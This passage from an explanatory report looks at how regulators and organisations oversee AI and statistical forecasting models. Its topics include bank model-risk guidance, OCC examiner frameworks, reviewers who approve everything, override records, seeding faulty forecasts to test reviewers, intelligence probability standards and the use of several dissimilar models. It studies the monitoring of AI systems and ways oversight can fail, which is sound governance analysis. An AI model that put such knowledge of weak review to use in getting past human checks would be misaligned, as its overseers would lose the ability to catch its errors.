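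These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody can yet say whether they change how people behave. For most of the listed uses, the maker will assess its own system before selling it, and national authorities can investigate later.

Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. People in Berger and colleagues' datasets already rejected most of the AI's corrections when their first answer was wrong, so a warning that only made them more sceptical could worsen their decisions.

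### How banks should question a model

Bank supervisors have more experience with this problem because banks have long used statistical models to predict defaults and value investments. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

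In the version published by the FDIC (2024), the people who check a model should not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They need explicit authority to challenge the builders and users and to take problems to senior managers. Supervisors looked for evidence that this authority was real, such as cases in which a bank had changed a model because of a check. Banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year.

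The guidance explains that the model's users can't do this job alone because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. If a model overvalues a trading desk's investments, for example, the traders look successful and have no reason to complain. They may even conclude that the model is safe because its results have been good for the bank.

Banks were also supposed to record when and why staff ignored, changed or reversed a model's output, and to check later whether these overrides had worked. Frequent overrides, or ones that consistently improved the results, were a sign that the model needed repair. Banks could also use the records to find bad overrides, such as the overly optimistic sales adjustments that Fildes and colleagues found.

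On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. It doesn't mention overrides and sets no minimum frequency for reviews. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

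The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. It therefore covers a bank's use of a regression to predict defaults, but not its use of an LLM for the same prediction. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin released the same day, that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI.

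The agencies attribute the revision to their experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They don't report measuring whether yearly reviews or override records improved banks' decisions. Researchers could now compare banks that keep these practices with banks that drop them, though the comparison would be imperfect because the more careful banks will probably be the ones that keep them.

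### Reviewers who approve everything

Regulators have since turned to the AI that the April guidance did not cover. Tolomia (2026) reports that by summer the Federal Reserve and the OCC were bringing up AI in every routine bank examination, mainly to find out what banks were doing. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) adds that US regulators were asking whether people remained involved in key decisions.

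A bank can truthfully say that a person reviews its AI's recommendations even if that person approves whatever appears on the screen. A reviewer who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is too little time to check a forecast's sources. The review may then be worse than none, because it lets managers blame the reviewer for a mistake the reviewer had no real chance of catching.

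The OCC addressed this objection on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), says a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject an AI system's action or stop it. The OCC also recognises that approving large numbers of actions can undermine oversight. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), someone who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight.

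The amount of control should depend on what could go wrong. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated LLM that only drafts internal memos. Likewise, a 70% forecast in a newsletter needs less checking than the same number in a system that trades automatically. The OCC also wants banks to keep enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

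The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks may follow it anyway because it shows what examiners are likely to ask. It doesn't cover state-chartered banks, but state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own version. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk levels for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

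Giving reviewers time and authority lets them reject bad forecasts, but neither this nor their approval rate shows whether they do. If a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it has a 100% approval rate. A careful reviewer who catches 30 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 20 good recommendations approves 95%, as does a reviewer who rejects 50 at random.

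A record of overrides can distinguish a careful reviewer from one who overrides at random, but it takes a long time. Suppose a model keeps giving a 70% chance to events that have an even chance, and a reviewer lowers each of these forecasts to 50%. This improves the Brier score by 0.04 on average, but on any one question it improves the score by 0.24 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.16 if it does. It would take about 200 unrelated overrides to have an 80% chance of showing that the reviewer was helping, or about 4,000 forecasts if the reviewer overrides one in 20.

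A forecast can at least be checked against the outcome whether or not the reviewer accepted it, because everyone learns who won an election. A bank, by contrast, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

An organisation could get a faster answer by secretly adding faulty forecasts to the reviewer's queue, such as one that assumes a candidate is still running after she has withdrawn. The share the reviewer catches would show whether they are really checking the forecasts. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The method works best for obvious faults, and a reviewer who catches those could still miss a forecast that is subtly overconfident.

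### Protecting private investors

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers whose technology predicts or steers investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to find any conflicts of interest in these tools and eliminate them or neutralise their effect, not just disclose them to customers. For example, a trading app's algorithm might come to show more dramatic price forecasts because they make customers trade more, which earns the firm more fees.

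Critics objected that the SEC had defined the technology so broadly that the rule could apply to an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even if it had become law, it would not have protected investors from honest but wrong forecasts, because it dealt with firms' motives, not accuracy. It also applied only to brokers and advisers, so it would have done little about a general chatbot from a company that is neither.

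European regulators have tried warning investors directly. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority and national regulators told people who use AI for investing that its answers can be inaccurate or out of date and that they shouldn't rely on it alone. They also pointed out that the companies behind public AI tools may not be authorised to give financial advice, in which case they don't have an adviser's duty to act in the customer's interest. (The warnings about herding are separate and concern the whole market.)

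Nobody checks whether investors follow this advice. The participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment lacked the knowledge to recognise bad advice, and a general warning doesn't provide it. Such a warning may also discourage people from using good forecasts.

### Standards for intelligence analysts

US intelligence analysts must use standard terms for probabilities under Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current form dates from 2015. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, for example, and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5%. Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. Intelligence agencies evaluate samples of their own reports against these standards.

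The terms prevent some misunderstandings, but they discard information. *Value of Precision* (Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing numbers with broader categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss did not depend on extreme forecasts or short time horizons.

Using a phrase instead of a number makes a typical forecast only slightly less accurate. If an analyst has good reason to say 57% but writes "likely", and the reader takes this to mean 67.5%, the middle of the range, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.011. The difference can matter more for a decision. An ambassador who would evacuate staff if the risk of an attack exceeded 70% can't tell from "likely" whether to do so. At the low end, "almost no chance" covers both a 1% risk and a 5% risk.

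The directive sets no separate test for AI forecasts, but its standards apply when an analyst uses one in a report. The duty to describe sources is probably the most useful, because an AI forecast may largely repeat a market price or an election model cited beside it. Analysts can explain this only if the forecasting company tells them what sources its system used.

### Keeping people and using different models

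One proposal is to keep teams of human forecasters even after AI systems match their accuracy. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how the Good Judgment Project, a research team in IARPA's tournament, made forecasters more accurate by training them, having them work in teams and putting the top 2% into elite teams. The researchers analysed the gains with a model in which forecasts improve through less bias (errors that lean in one direction), less noise (random scatter) and more information.

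That model helps show what a human team could still contribute. AI systems already reduce noise by averaging many runs, so adding people for that purpose would waste money. People are more useful if they have information that the AI lacks, such as what a minister said in a private meeting. They may also have different biases, which would partly cancel the AI's. A team chosen for its contacts and regional knowledge might therefore add more than one chosen only for its past scores.

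A human team is also a backup. Greenberg Traurig lists tested fallback procedures among the OCC's suggested controls for AI agents. A department would need such procedures too if its forecasting service failed during a crisis. But human forecasters are slow and expensive, and a team that only takes over in emergencies gets no practice. A department might reasonably keep a small team that forecasts regularly on a few important subjects, and use AI for everything else.

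Another proposal is to use several dissimilar models, and bank supervisors have recommended something similar for years. In the 2011 guidance, they suggested that banks could allow some models only alongside others, and should investigate when two models give very different results. They also warned that agreement between models could give a bank false comfort. The Federal Reserve now tells banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods.

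A second model gives more protection the more its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose two models each get 10 of the same 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about nine of the first model's ten mistakes, so a person who investigates every disagreement could catch those nine. If the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes, that person could catch only five, and the other five would look especially reliable because both models agree.

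Greenberg Traurig notes that many software companies build their products on another company's AI, so a bank can depend on a supplier it has no contract with. Similarly, a government that bought forecasts from two start-ups could be paying twice for the same LLM. It could ask each company which models and data it uses, but the answers might soon be out of date. A better check is to compare the two companies' past errors on the same questions, after allowing for outcomes that nobody could have foreseen.

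Different models might also improve one another's forecasts before anyone sees them. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 Metaculus questions by letting GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 revise their forecasts after seeing each other's. Some groups mixed the three models and others used copies of one, and the researchers varied whether group members had the same information. This design can help separate the benefit of different models from that of different evidence. The distinction matters to a buyer because a second search of local sources may be cheaper than a second model. The survey of AI forecasting agents mentioned earlier reports that discussion helped mixed groups but not groups of copies.

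Letting the models discuss their forecasts makes oversight harder, though. Once they have revised their forecasts towards each other, a person can no longer use their disagreement as a warning. A department that wants both the discussion and the warning should save each model's forecast before the discussion starts.
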